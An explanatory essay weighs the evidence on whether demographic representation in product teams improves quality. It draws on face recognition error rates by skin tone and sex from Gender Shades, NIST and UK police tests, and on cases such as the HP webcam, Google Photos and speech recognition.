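# Does representation in product teams improve product quality? The evidence, including products that work worse on darker skin

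## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Representation in a product team means that the people who make a product include members of the groups that will use it or be affected by it. The team here is everyone who decides what the product does and whether it is ready, including engineers, designers, researchers, testers and managers. Many companies, researchers and campaigners say that representation makes products better. Their best-known example is face recognition software that makes more errors on darker skin. They argue that a team with darker-skinned members would have noticed the fault.

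The strong form of the claim is that representative teams build better products in general. The narrow form is that they catch faults that affect their members' own groups, such as a camera that exposes dark skin badly or speech software that makes errors with an accent. The narrow form could be true and the strong form false, for instance if a mixed team caught every such fault but argued more and shipped late.

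Discussion of either form tends to merge three questions: whether the fault exists, whether the make-up of the team caused it, and whether a different team would have caught it. Proving that the fault exists answers only the first. The second and third can also have different answers. For example, if developers trained a system on a public photo archive that any team would have used, the team's make-up did not cause the fault, but a tester with dark skin might still have found it before release.

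### Measuring a fault that falls on one group

A performance gap is a difference between groups of people in how often a product fails. An overall average can hide this gap. If a product fails for 1% of 900 light-skinned users and 10% of 100 dark-skinned users, it fails for 19 of 1,000 users, or only 1.9% overall. Testing by group means measuring the error rate separately for each group.

Face recognition software compares two images, computes a similarity score, and declares a match if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A false positive is a match between images of two different people, which can let a stranger into a phone or send the police to the wrong person. A false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person, which can lock the owner out of a phone. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so an error rate means little unless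 the threshold is also known. Government and academic tests have found that the same threshold can produce quite different error rates in different groups. For database searches, testers use the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match.

Race is a crude way to sort the people in such a test, because a camera or an optical sensor responds to reflected light and skin tone varies widely within any race. Many studies use the Fitzpatrick scale instead. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to classify white patients by how readily their skin burns or tans, and dermatologists later added two types for brown and black skin, making six. The Monk scale, created by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and describes appearance rather than reaction to the sun. Google adopted it for its image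 products in place of the Fitzpatrick scale, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). The choice of scale affects what a test can find, because a fault that affects only the darkest skin can disappear into the average if one category pools several dark tones.

Studies of teams rarely count faults in this way. Most report a correlation, written r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Its square is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. If the correlation between a team's diversity and its results is 0.1, diversity accounts for 1% of the variation in results; if it is 0.3, diversity accounts for 9%. These studies usually separate demographic diversity (sex, race, ethnicity, age, nationality) from job-related diversity (function, training, length of service),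 and a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

### Three routes from team to product

A team's make-up could affect its product in several ways, and advocates seldom specify which they mean. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) argue in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* that vague calls for diversity lead to programmes with no effect on the technology and to misreadings of the experiments that test them.

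The simplest way representation could improve quality is through experience. A team member from the affected group runs into a fault while using the product, or foresees it from having met similar ones. Monk told the Associated Press that older cameras sometimes made darker-skinned people look ridiculous, and a person with dark skin would see that in the first photograph. Other faults can't be detected by any single user. Suppose a face recognition system falsely matches one pair of strangers in 1,000 in one group and one in 100,000 in another. A tester from either group who tried it against a hundred strangers would most likely see no false match, so finding the gap would require a large test that compared the groups.

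Belonging to a group does not guarantee the insight either. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw on standpoint theory, a school of philosophy holding that marginalised people can, in some contexts, understand institutions better than the people those institutions favour. Standpoint theorists stress that this understanding takes active engagement with the issue, that belonging to the group only makes it more likely, and that whether it helps in a given case is an empirical question. A person's role on the product team also matters, since a dark-skinned engineer who maintains the billing database may never test the camera on herself.

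Representation could also improve quality if people with different backgrounds make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss a fault 30% of the time will both miss it 9% of the time if their misses are independent, and 30% of the time if they always miss the same things. Error correlation is the degree to which two people, or the models they build, make the same mistakes, and researchers have used formal models to work out when lowering it helps. A mixed group whose errors are less correlated could cancel some of its members' mistakes, including those that have nothing to do with anyone's own group. This mechanism is therefore the natural support for the strong form of the claim.

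The argument that mixed teams draw on a wider range of knowledge can fail, since a team can be mixed by race and sex while all its members trained in the same department and think about the task in the same way. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga say this benefit depends on demographic differences going along with differences in relevant knowledge and skill. They also describe a mechanism that does not need that condition. People in homogeneous groups tend to assume that their colleagues already know what they know, so they leave things unsaid, and they are slower to voice dissent. Being in a mixed group can reduce both habits. The same research found that members of mixed groups could perform better while feeling less comfortable and less certain, which is a reason to distrust studies that ask teams to rate their own performance.

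Members may also choose different problems. Before anyone writes code, someone decides what to build, for whom, and what will count as success. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because of racial disparities in access to care and in spending. A programmer told to predict cost could have done so perfectly and still produced the same fault. Any effect of representation on these decisions would show in which products exist and what their makers aim for, so a comparison of error rates on a fixed task would miss it.

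### Who argues what

An early and influential statement of the claim came from the AI Now Institute, then at New York University. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) described discrimination in the AI workforce and bias in AI systems as "two versions of the same problem", and argued that neither could be solved without work on the other. They reported that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and that Black employees made up 2.5% of Google's whole workforce. They also cited lawsuits over harassment and pay, and a series of product failures.

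The failures do not all support the argument in the same way. An experimental Amazon tool ranked job applicants by learning from the company's past hires, and it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The workforce shaped that product through the hiring records on which the engineers trained it. This differs from a blind spot among the engineers, who found the bias and tried to remove it. They failed, and the company dropped the tool. West and colleagues do not describe who those engineers were. On face analysis, they relay the explanation that the training datasets consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned, male-looking faces. They recommend trials before release, independent auditing and continued monitoring, alongside changes in hiring. They also doubt that equal accuracy is always a gain, since police may use a more accurate system against the people it used to misread, so their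 idea of "better" includes deciding not to build something.

The strong form of the claim still appears in current guidance. *Diverse Team*, an entry in a catalogue for project managers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, states that a diverse team "can effectively eliminate bias". It lists degraded communication and lower productivity as drawbacks. Its examples of known uses include Google's 2022 diversity report and the inclusion efforts of Microsoft and Meta. These examples show that companies have adopted the practice, but they contain no measurements of a product before and after, so they don't support the claim that it eliminates bias.

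Bano and Zowghi (2026), writing for the same agency, are more careful. They argue that technical fixes are not enough, because people decide which data to collect, how to label them and what risk to accept, and that anyone investigating a biased system should ask "who was missing when those decisions were made". They also want development teams to test how errors and harms are distributed across groups. Advocates and sceptics can agree on that test, but they disagree over whether the make-up of the team adds anything once a company runs it.

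Sceptics think the cause lies in data and testing. They mainly cite an experiment by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, who found no evidence that female or minority engineers produced less biased code, and concluded that biased predictions were "mostly caused by biased training data". Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept the finding but argue that it applies more narrowly. The engineers worked alone. The experimenters had already fixed the task (predicting mathematics scores from biographical data) and the measure of success, and had disguised the names of the variables. Nobody could correct a colleague, question the target or recognise a suspicious variable by its name. The result therefore counts against the idea that an engineer's identity improves code when they work alone on a task already defined for them, as many engineers do, but it leaves the other possibilities open.

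*Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of March 26, 2026, asserts nearly the reverse of the strong claim. According to the order, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities jeopardise the collaboration and problem-solving on which high-quality work depends. The order cites no study. It also defines the forbidden activities as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity in hiring, contracting and similar decisions, which is different from representation. A company could have a representative team without such treatment, or practise such treatment and still lack a representative team.

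### The missing comparison

A randomized experiment would do much to settle the question. A company would give many teams the same product brief, data, budget and deadline, and assign people to them at random so that the teams differed in composition but not in skill. Outsiders who didn't know which team had built each product would then test how well it worked for each group of users. Random assignment matters because a company that recruits widely may also spend more on testing, and an ordinary comparison between companies would then attribute the effect of that spending to the recruits. The experiment needs many teams because any two teams differ in many ways besides composition.

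This design gives every team the same data and brief, which isolates the effect of who does the work but prevents anyone from asking for different data or a different product. Measuring the effect of those choices would require a second version in which the teams chose the data and the brief themselves. Such trials would be expensive because a firm would have to build one product dozens of times, and no company appears to have published one for a commercial product.

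Advocates often cite lists of failures by homogeneous teams, but testing whether composition matters requires comparing the failure rates of homogeneous and mixed teams. Google's workforce was 2.5% Black, according to AI Now. If Google had assigned people at random to teams of ten, about 78% of the teams would have had no Black member. Even if composition made no difference, those teams would have produced about 78% of the products that failed on dark skin, and about 78% of those that worked well. A list of failures leaves out the products that worked, so it can't establish the failure rate for either kind of team.

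Bano and Zowghi report that almost half of the AI incidents they reviewed involved a diversity or inclusion issue. This is a good reason to take the faults seriously, but a collection of reported incidents contains no working products for comparison. Faults that a team finds and fixes before release also rarely become public, so the record lacks both the catches that would count most in favour of representation and the catches by homogeneous teams. The bias in Amazon's tool became public because Reuters reported it.

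### The retreat from diversity programmes since 2025

The American debate over diversity has changed considerably since President Trump returned to office. In January 2025 he signed *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025), and within weeks Google had dropped some of its diversity hiring targets (Fortune, 2025). An order in March 2026 then required agencies to include a ban on "racially discriminatory DEI activities" in federal contracts, with cancellation as a possible penalty. Since 2023, 61 companies in the S&P 100 have also removed explicit diversity criteria for new directors, according to *Almost all top U.S. companies had board diversity rules* (Green and Sirtori, 2026). Board criteria are only distantly related to product teams, however, and the retreat is not universal. In a survey described in *DEI Isn't Dead* (Hill, 2026), 80%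 of US organisations said they remained committed to workplace inclusion.

The pressure also reached work on the products themselves. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies over past efforts to "advance equity" in AI, and the Commerce Department's standards branch removed fairness from its appeal to outside researchers, according to Broadband Breakfast. That July the White House announced that it would remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from federal AI safety guidelines, Michigan Public (2025) reported. A company can test its products by group without using hiring preferences, or the reverse, but both practices now carry the same political label. Monk expects part of the work to survive for commercial reasons. He said Google wants its products to work in India, China and Africa, and he called that aim "kind of DEI-immune", but he worried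 about funding for new projects.

The most direct loss for research is data. Google, Meta and Microsoft have stopped publishing figures on the make-up of their workforces (Allwork.Space, *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens*, 2025). In July 2026 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to scrap the demographic reports it had used since 1966 (Olson, *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*, 2026). Both kinds of data had weaknesses. Companies defined the categories in their own reports, and the federal forms broke a workforce down by job category, which does not show who worked on a particular product. But they let researchers make rough comparisons between companies, which becomes harder without them.

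## Tests of face recognition by race, sex and skin tone

*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), is the best-known audit of face software by skin tone. In April and May 2017 they ran photographs through commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female.

Existing photo collections contained too few dark faces to be a good basis for such a test. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in one US government collection. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist gave each face a Fitzpatrick skin type, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table gives the share of each group that each system misclassified.

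| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the photographs and accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could have advertised a product that was right about 90% of the time. Sorting the results by skin tone alone would also have hidden that Face++'s gap by skin tone was entirely among women. It did as well on darker men as on lighter men.

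The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the 437 South Africans separately, whose portraits had consistent lighting and pose and whose skin tones varied most. They did this because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so poor photographs could have produced the same pattern. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the South African set and nobody else. The set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, a small sample, but it had more than 150 darker-skinned women and more than 190 darker-skinned men. They also cautioned that skin tone may not be the whole cause, because it can correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

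### Guessing sex and recognising a person

People often cite these results as evidence about face recognition, which the audit did not test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement body, complains in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) that critics have widely used studies of sex classification to condemn the accuracy of face recognition, a different technology.

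A sex classification system assigns a photograph one of two labels that its makers chose in advance. A recognition system turns each photograph into a set of numbers and scores how similar two sets are, so it needs no built-in list of people. A program could label a woman as a man in every photograph and still tell her apart from everyone else. Both kinds of system may learn from similarly skewed photographs, so an accuracy gap between groups in one is a reason to look for a gap in the other, but the gaps can differ in size and even in direction.

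The confusion has lasted. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), in which Essex Police considered how its face recognition cameras might affect different groups, still lists *Gender Shades* among the relevant studies of ethnic bias in the technology.

### NIST's measurements

Grother and colleagues measured the equivalent effects in face recognition itself. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other images, they used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

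False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration applications, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe, though a number of algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. In the mugshots, rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had higher rates than men, but this difference was smaller than the differences by race. Children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

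False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and the order of the groups depended on the photographs. Black and white people had the lowest rates in the mugshots, which police take with a standard set-up that works well across races. People born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the border photographs, which officials take quickly and in poor conditions. In most of these algorithms, groups differed more in how often the software mistook strangers for each other, so the popular idea that it fails to recognise dark-skinned people describes the smaller gap.

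Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate search algorithms. An average across face recognition algorithms is therefore of little use for judging any one product, and the researchers advise owners to test their own algorithm on their own images. Many of the 189 algorithms were prototypes that may not have been for sale.

They also criticise how academics report such tests. Most studies compare groups' false negative rates at the same false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. Real systems nearly always apply one threshold to everyone, so the academic method hides differences in false positives, where NIST found the largest gaps.

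NIST has continued the measurements in *FRTE Demographics*, which covers algorithms that compare two photographs. Its tables date from March 2025. The testers set each algorithm's threshold so that it falsely matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of strangers overall, then measure the false match rate for each of 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The strangers in each pair share a region, age band and sex, which makes them harder to tell apart than a random pair. For each algorithm, the tables give the worst group's rate divided by the best group's.

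In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between groups persisted in the latest results, even as the ranking of the leading algorithms changed. Individual developers have made progress. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for older West African women, the group on which its software made most errors, fell clearly between 2018 and 2024.

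A false match rate of 3 in 100,000 per comparison can lead to a much higher chance of a false match in a database search, because the search can involve many comparisons. Suppose a system compares the new photograph with every stored one, and that the comparisons are independent. Against 10,000 strangers from the person's own group, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000, or about 26%. For a group with a tenth of that error rate, the chance is about 3%. Some search algorithms work in other ways, which may be part of the reason some of them showed no gap in 2019. NIST says their gaps need separate tests.

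### The UK Police National Database

British police can compare a face from a shop camera or phone image with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, from Cognitec, returns a list of the most similar faces. In December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute.

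The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from agencies for film extras and from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513. But it also returns someone even when the right person isn't in the database, so the laboratory repeated the analysis at several thresholds.

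| Threshold | Asian, found when present | Black, found when present | White, found when present | Asian, false match when absent | Black, false match when absent | White, false match when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

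At 0.80, 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database would return a stranger about 4 times if those people were white, 400 times if they were Asian and 550 times if they were Black. The figure for Black people averages two very different rates, 40 in 10,000 for men and 990 in 10,000 for women. A test that sorted people only by race would have overstated the risk for Black men more than tenfold and understated it for Black women by almost half.

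The false match rate for white volunteers has a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) as large as the rate itself, which suggests that only one of the 168 produced a false match. That rate is too uncertain to support dividing 5.5 by 0.04 and concluding that the software is 137 times worse for Black people. The rate for Black women comes from 60 volunteers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 15%. Even the bottom of that range is more than ten times the rate for Black men, so there is little doubt that the gap between Black women and Black men is large.

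The threshold also affects how large the gap appears. When it is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate falls from over 100 to about 4, while the difference between them grows from about 5 percentage points to 39. The lower threshold looks fairer by the ratio, even though half of all searches for Black people who are not in the database then return a stranger. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which concluded more generally that no single fairness measure reliably captures bias between groups.

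A false match in this system can make a suspect of the stranger whose old custody photograph comes up, but it does not harm the person in the shop camera's image. The two usually belong to the same group, so who is harmed also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory therefore recalculated its results as if each group's share of searches matched its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women were 37% of the false matches at the top of the list when each group was searched for equally often, and 9% when searches matched arrests. That 9% is still well above their share of the laboratory's arrest data, which was about 1%. White people were 82% of arrests and 43% of the false matches.

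The Home Office's *Summary* says that at the setting police use, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at settings of about 0.80 and below, so police were probably working in the range where the gap in false matches is large. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match before acting on it. The laboratory did not test how many false matches they catch, or whether they catch them equally well for every group. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm.

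### Two tests of the Essex cameras

Police in Essex scan the faces of passers-by with cameras on marked vans. Software compares the faces with a watchlist of wanted and missing people, and an alert can lead an officer to stop someone. The force commissioned two tests of the software, which comes from the Israeli company Corsight. Both tests were published in March 2026, and their results seemed to conflict.

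In the University of Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past the cameras during real deployments in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At the force's threshold of 55, on a scale from 1 to 100, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist (Biometric Update, *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*). It identified men more often than women. Black participants were 27% more likely to be identified than everyone else (*Algorithm bias halts Essex police facial recognition trial*, 2026). If this is a simple ratio of rates, the system identified about 60% of Black participants and 48% of the others.

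The other test was the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used video recorded in 2022 of the same 401 volunteers as in the database test, walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. The system compared their faces with a watchlist of 180,000 faces. At a threshold of 55, it identified 89% of the volunteers, ranging from 94% of Black men to 86% of white men. Differences that large among the six groups by ethnicity and sex would arise by chance about 15% of the time if there were no real gap, so the laboratory did not consider them statistically significant.

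The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In both, the system was best at identifying Black people or Black men, and a non-significant result does not rule out a gap. The gap the laboratory found is also hard to interpret, because the share of volunteers identified varied from 84% to 93% between filming days, and more Black volunteers than usual attended on the day with the highest share. Some of the difference between groups may have come from the light or the camera position.

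It is less clear why one test found a success rate of 51% and the other 89%. Harder conditions in Chelmsford may have widened the differences between groups, just as those differences shrank in the database test once the software was finding almost everyone. The local data ethics committee told the police not to disregard either result and suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why the results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

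Essex Police's account of false alerts is more reassuring than the evidence. Its *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary of both tests, states that neither found evidence that the algorithm disproportionately misidentifies people. But the Cambridge researchers recorded six false matches, four of them of Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. They called this imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone", though suggestive rather than conclusive, in a passage quoted in Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*. If false matches were independent and equally likely for every observation, four or more of the six would be of Black people about 3% of the time. But they may not have been independent, because the actors walked past repeatedly and one person with a chance resemblance could account for several matches.

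Such clustering occurred in the laboratory's test, where all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55 came from three people. Seven alerts are too few to compare groups. At a threshold of 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the gap between groups became statistically significant. The system falsely matched Black women on 2.67% of their walks past the camera and white volunteers on none. In an earlier test of NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, the laboratory also found that false matches of Black people became disproportionate as the threshold fell, Computer Weekly reported.

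Nonetheless, the National Physical Laboratory judged the Essex system equitable at 50 for a watchlist of 1,800 people but not for one of 18,000. A shorter list gives fewer chances of a false match, so the expected false alert rate for Black women falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 3,700. Police guidance suggests staying below 1 in 1,000. The relative gap between groups is the same on both lists. The test therefore counted the system as equitable if no group's false alert rate was high enough to matter, which is a reasonable standard for an operator but does not require equal treatment.

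Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge results and asked the supplier for improvements. It also asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, about the threshold. He advised against going below 50 except in special circumstances, because of false alarms, and against going above 55, because the cameras would miss people who were a danger to the public. A threshold of 51 would have identified 1.7% more people but produced 0.23% more false alarms, a trade-off he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. The force kept the threshold at 55, which it had used from the start.

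Its operational record looks good. Jennings counts 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts and four false ones up to February 2026. Since resuming, the force has carried out 22 deployments with 57 arrests and no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*. But these records can't confirm or refute the gap that the Cambridge study found, because they don't include how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. That number is needed to measure how often the system identifies each group, and only an experiment with known participants provides it.

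### Who is harmed

In Essex the software appears to work better on Black faces, in the sense that it identifies the right person more often. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if he is Black. The same gap would help police find a missing Black teenager, and on a phone it would mean Black owners were locked out less often. Whether a higher rate of correct identification helps or burdens people therefore depends on whether they want the system to recognise them.

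A high false positive rate harms a group by making its members' phones less secure and bringing them more suspicion from the police. A false negative usually means the phone's owner has to try again, but Grother and colleagues point out that it would help someone committing passport fraud.

The threshold determines which of these errors a group suffers. In the Police National Database test, at a threshold of 0.90, nobody was falsely matched, but the software was least likely to find Black people who were in the database. At 0.80, it found Black and white people about equally often, but Black women had by far the most false matches. Claims that the software fails to recognise Black people and that it wrongly implicates them can therefore both be correct, at different thresholds.

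Some investigators set no threshold and always ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. Every search for someone who is not in the database then returns 50 wrong people, whatever the person's race, so the false positive rate is the same for every group. The outcome depends on the officer who reviews the list. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task and that their accuracy can vary with their own race and sex and with those of the faces.

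### What the tests leave out

These results are only weak evidence about whether a tester from the affected group would have found the fault. If a Black woman on Cognitec's staff had run ten photographs of herself against the laboratory's database at a threshold of 0.80, and every search had carried the average 9.9% risk of a false match, she would have had about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. But results varied so much between the 60 Black women in the test that a minority of them probably accounted for most of the false matches, and many may have had none. A tester who saw a false match would also not have known that it happened to her more often than to her colleagues.

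The tests recorded how the software performed on photographs and collected no information about the people who built it. NIST's results identify only the company behind each algorithm, and Buolamwini and Gebru noted that the three companies' documentation contained no information about the training data they had used. The developer's country is the closest substitute, but a poor one, because a Chinese company and an American one are likely to differ in their training photographs as well as their staff. If NIST's 99 developers had also reported the make-up of their teams, researchers could have checked whether mixed teams produced smaller gaps between groups, though not whether the teams were the reason.

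## How failures in cameras, medical sensors and speech software were noticed

Large tests measure error rates but seldom record who first noticed a fault. Journalists, researchers or the company involved have often recorded this for individual failures. The cases here come up often in arguments about representation. The relevant facts in each are what failed, how badly, who noticed, how long after release, and what has been documented about the team.

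### The webcam and the white mask

In December 2009, two people named Desi and Wanda filmed themselves in front of a computer that Hewlett-Packard (HP) was selling with a webcam that panned and zoomed to follow a face. The camera stayed still for Desi, who is Black, but began to move when Wanda, who is white, stepped into view, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam*. Desi and Wanda worked in an electronics store, according to Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged*.

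The video shows one test of two people in one room, and nobody appears to have published an error rate. HP blamed the lighting. Its software measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, which is harder to detect in dim light. Time's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* added that an overlit person with a fair complexion might have had the same problem.

The webcam was new, according to Tom's Hardware's *Face Tracking HP Webcams Can't Track Black Faces*, so customers found the fault soon after release. There is almost no information about the team. In a post copied in a forum thread of the same title, HP's spokesman wrote that he might work on any given day with colleagues from Japan to India and from Latin America to Europe. That describes HP's staff as a whole and doesn't show who tested the webcam. HP also said that it was investigating with "partners" and that the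 technology used standard algorithms, so the people who wrote the tracking software may not have worked for HP.

On his own, Desi would have learned only that the tracking didn't work. Comparing his result with Wanda's showed that it worked for her but not for him. Two colleagues of different races, with no special training, made that comparison in a shop. A mixed team at HP could have made it just as easily, and so could a white engineer who thought to ask a Black colleague to sit in front of the camera.

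Joy Buolamwini, who later led the *Gender Shades* audit, repeatedly encountered software that couldn't detect her face. In a 2016 talk, *How I'm Fighting Bias in Algorithms*, she recalled programming a robot to play peekaboo as a student at Georgia Tech. It couldn't detect her, so she used her roommate's face to finish the assignment and assumed somebody else would solve the problem. A start-up's robot in Hong Kong later failed to detect her because it ran the same generic software. At the MIT Media Lab, she found that face-tracking software detected her once she put on a white mask.

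Buolamwini was both a developer and a member of the affected group, and she noticed the fault at once. But she was building on software that other people had written, and the first time, she worked around the fault. There seems to be no record of the make-up of the team behind that software, or of how long it had been out when she first encountered it. Her story supports the idea that affected people notice such faults, but it also shows that noticing does little unless the person can change the product or report the fault to someone who will.

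### Upside-down videos and a label in Google Photos

One case that advocates like to cite has nothing to do with race. Bock and Welle (2014), Google's head of personnel and a colleague, described it in *You don't know what you don't know*, a post on the company's blog. They wrote that when YouTube launched its upload app for Apple devices, 5 to 10 percent of videos arrived upside down. The app suited people who held the phone in their right hand, but people usually hold it the other way up in their left. They said Google had unknowingly built an app that worked best for its "almost exclusively right-handed developer team".

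The story comes from a company source, so it is more than an anecdote, but it lacks detail. Bock and Welle worked in personnel and told it to introduce a workshop on unconscious bias. They don't give a date or the size of the team, or say who noticed the problem. Search Engine Roundtable's *YouTube Capture* (2013) reproduced a notice in which a YouTube employee described a "temporary issue" in version 1.4 of an iPhone app, which turned videos upside down if the record button had been on the left. That may have been a different incident. If it was the same one, an update introduced the fault, and an ordinary coding error would explain it at least as well as a blind spot in the original design.

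A later retelling, in a newsletter quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *In a world designed for the majority…*, puts the share at about 10 percent. It adds that engineers were puzzled and that internal testing missed the flaw, neither of which Bock and Welle mention.

The account also doesn't establish that the team was unrepresentative. About one person in ten is left-handed, so a team that matched the public would be about 90% right-handed, which many people would call "almost exclusively right-handed". And a right-handed tester could have found the fault by turning the phone around.

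The failure in Google Photos was more offensive and probably much rarer. Google released the app in May 2015. About a month later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York who did not work for Google, posted a screenshot showing that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the gorilla label instead of repairing the classifier, according to The Guardian Nigeria. The same article gives a second-hand figure of less than 1% for the Black share of technical staff across Google. The make-up of the Photos team seems never to have become public.

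Google published no rate for this error, so it is hard to say whether a Black tester would have seen it. Anyone who saw the label would have recognised the fault immediately, but it may have taken a very large number of photographs for the label to appear. If the error affected one Black user in five, a handful of Black testers would probably have seen it before release. If it affected one in 10,000, even an all-Black engineering team would probably have missed it, while a million Black users would have produced about a hundred complaints.

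### Colour film and speech recognition

For decades before manufacturers improved colour film, people with dark skin could see that it reproduced their skin badly. The communications scholar Lorna Roth recounts in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009) that photographic laboratories adjusted their colours against a reference picture of a light-skinned woman, known as a Shirley card after an early model. Film and printing that suited light skin lost detail in darker faces, most visibly when dark and light faces were in the same picture. Roth gives no error rate for this loss, which would have varied with the film, the lighting and the laboratory.

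Former Kodak staff told Roth that the pressure to render browns better came largely from makers of chocolate and wooden furniture, whose advertisements looked wrong. Kodak improved its film in the years that followed, and multiracial reference cards appeared in the 1990s. The people affected had seen the fault every time they collected their photographs, but they lacked the influence that corporate customers had over the company. A Black chemist at Kodak might have had some influence, or might have been ignored too. There seem to be no published figures on who designed the film.

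People who use speech recognition notice its errors but can't easily see that error rates differ between groups. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) measured the gap by running recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The measure was word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and was higher for Black speakers in all five systems. The Black speakers came from the eastern United States and the white speakers from California, so part of the difference could be regional. But the error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high on short, identical phrases spoken by both groups.

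Academics outside the companies published this comparison nine years after Apple put a voice assistant on its phones in 2011. The companies may have known earlier. The make-up of their speech teams does not seem to be public.

Black users had encountered the errors. Mengesha and colleagues (2021) asked African Americans to keep diaries of their experiences with voice technology, and many described changing the way they spoke so that the software would understand them. Users who adapt like this don't file complaints, and the company gets recordings that are easier to transcribe. The software also got about one word in five wrong for white users on this kind of speech, so a Black engineer who saw a bad transcript could reasonably have thought that the product was bad for everyone. If a Black and a white colleague had read the same page aloud, they might have noticed a gap as large as 35% versus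 19% of words wrong, though speakers vary so much that one pair could easily mislead.

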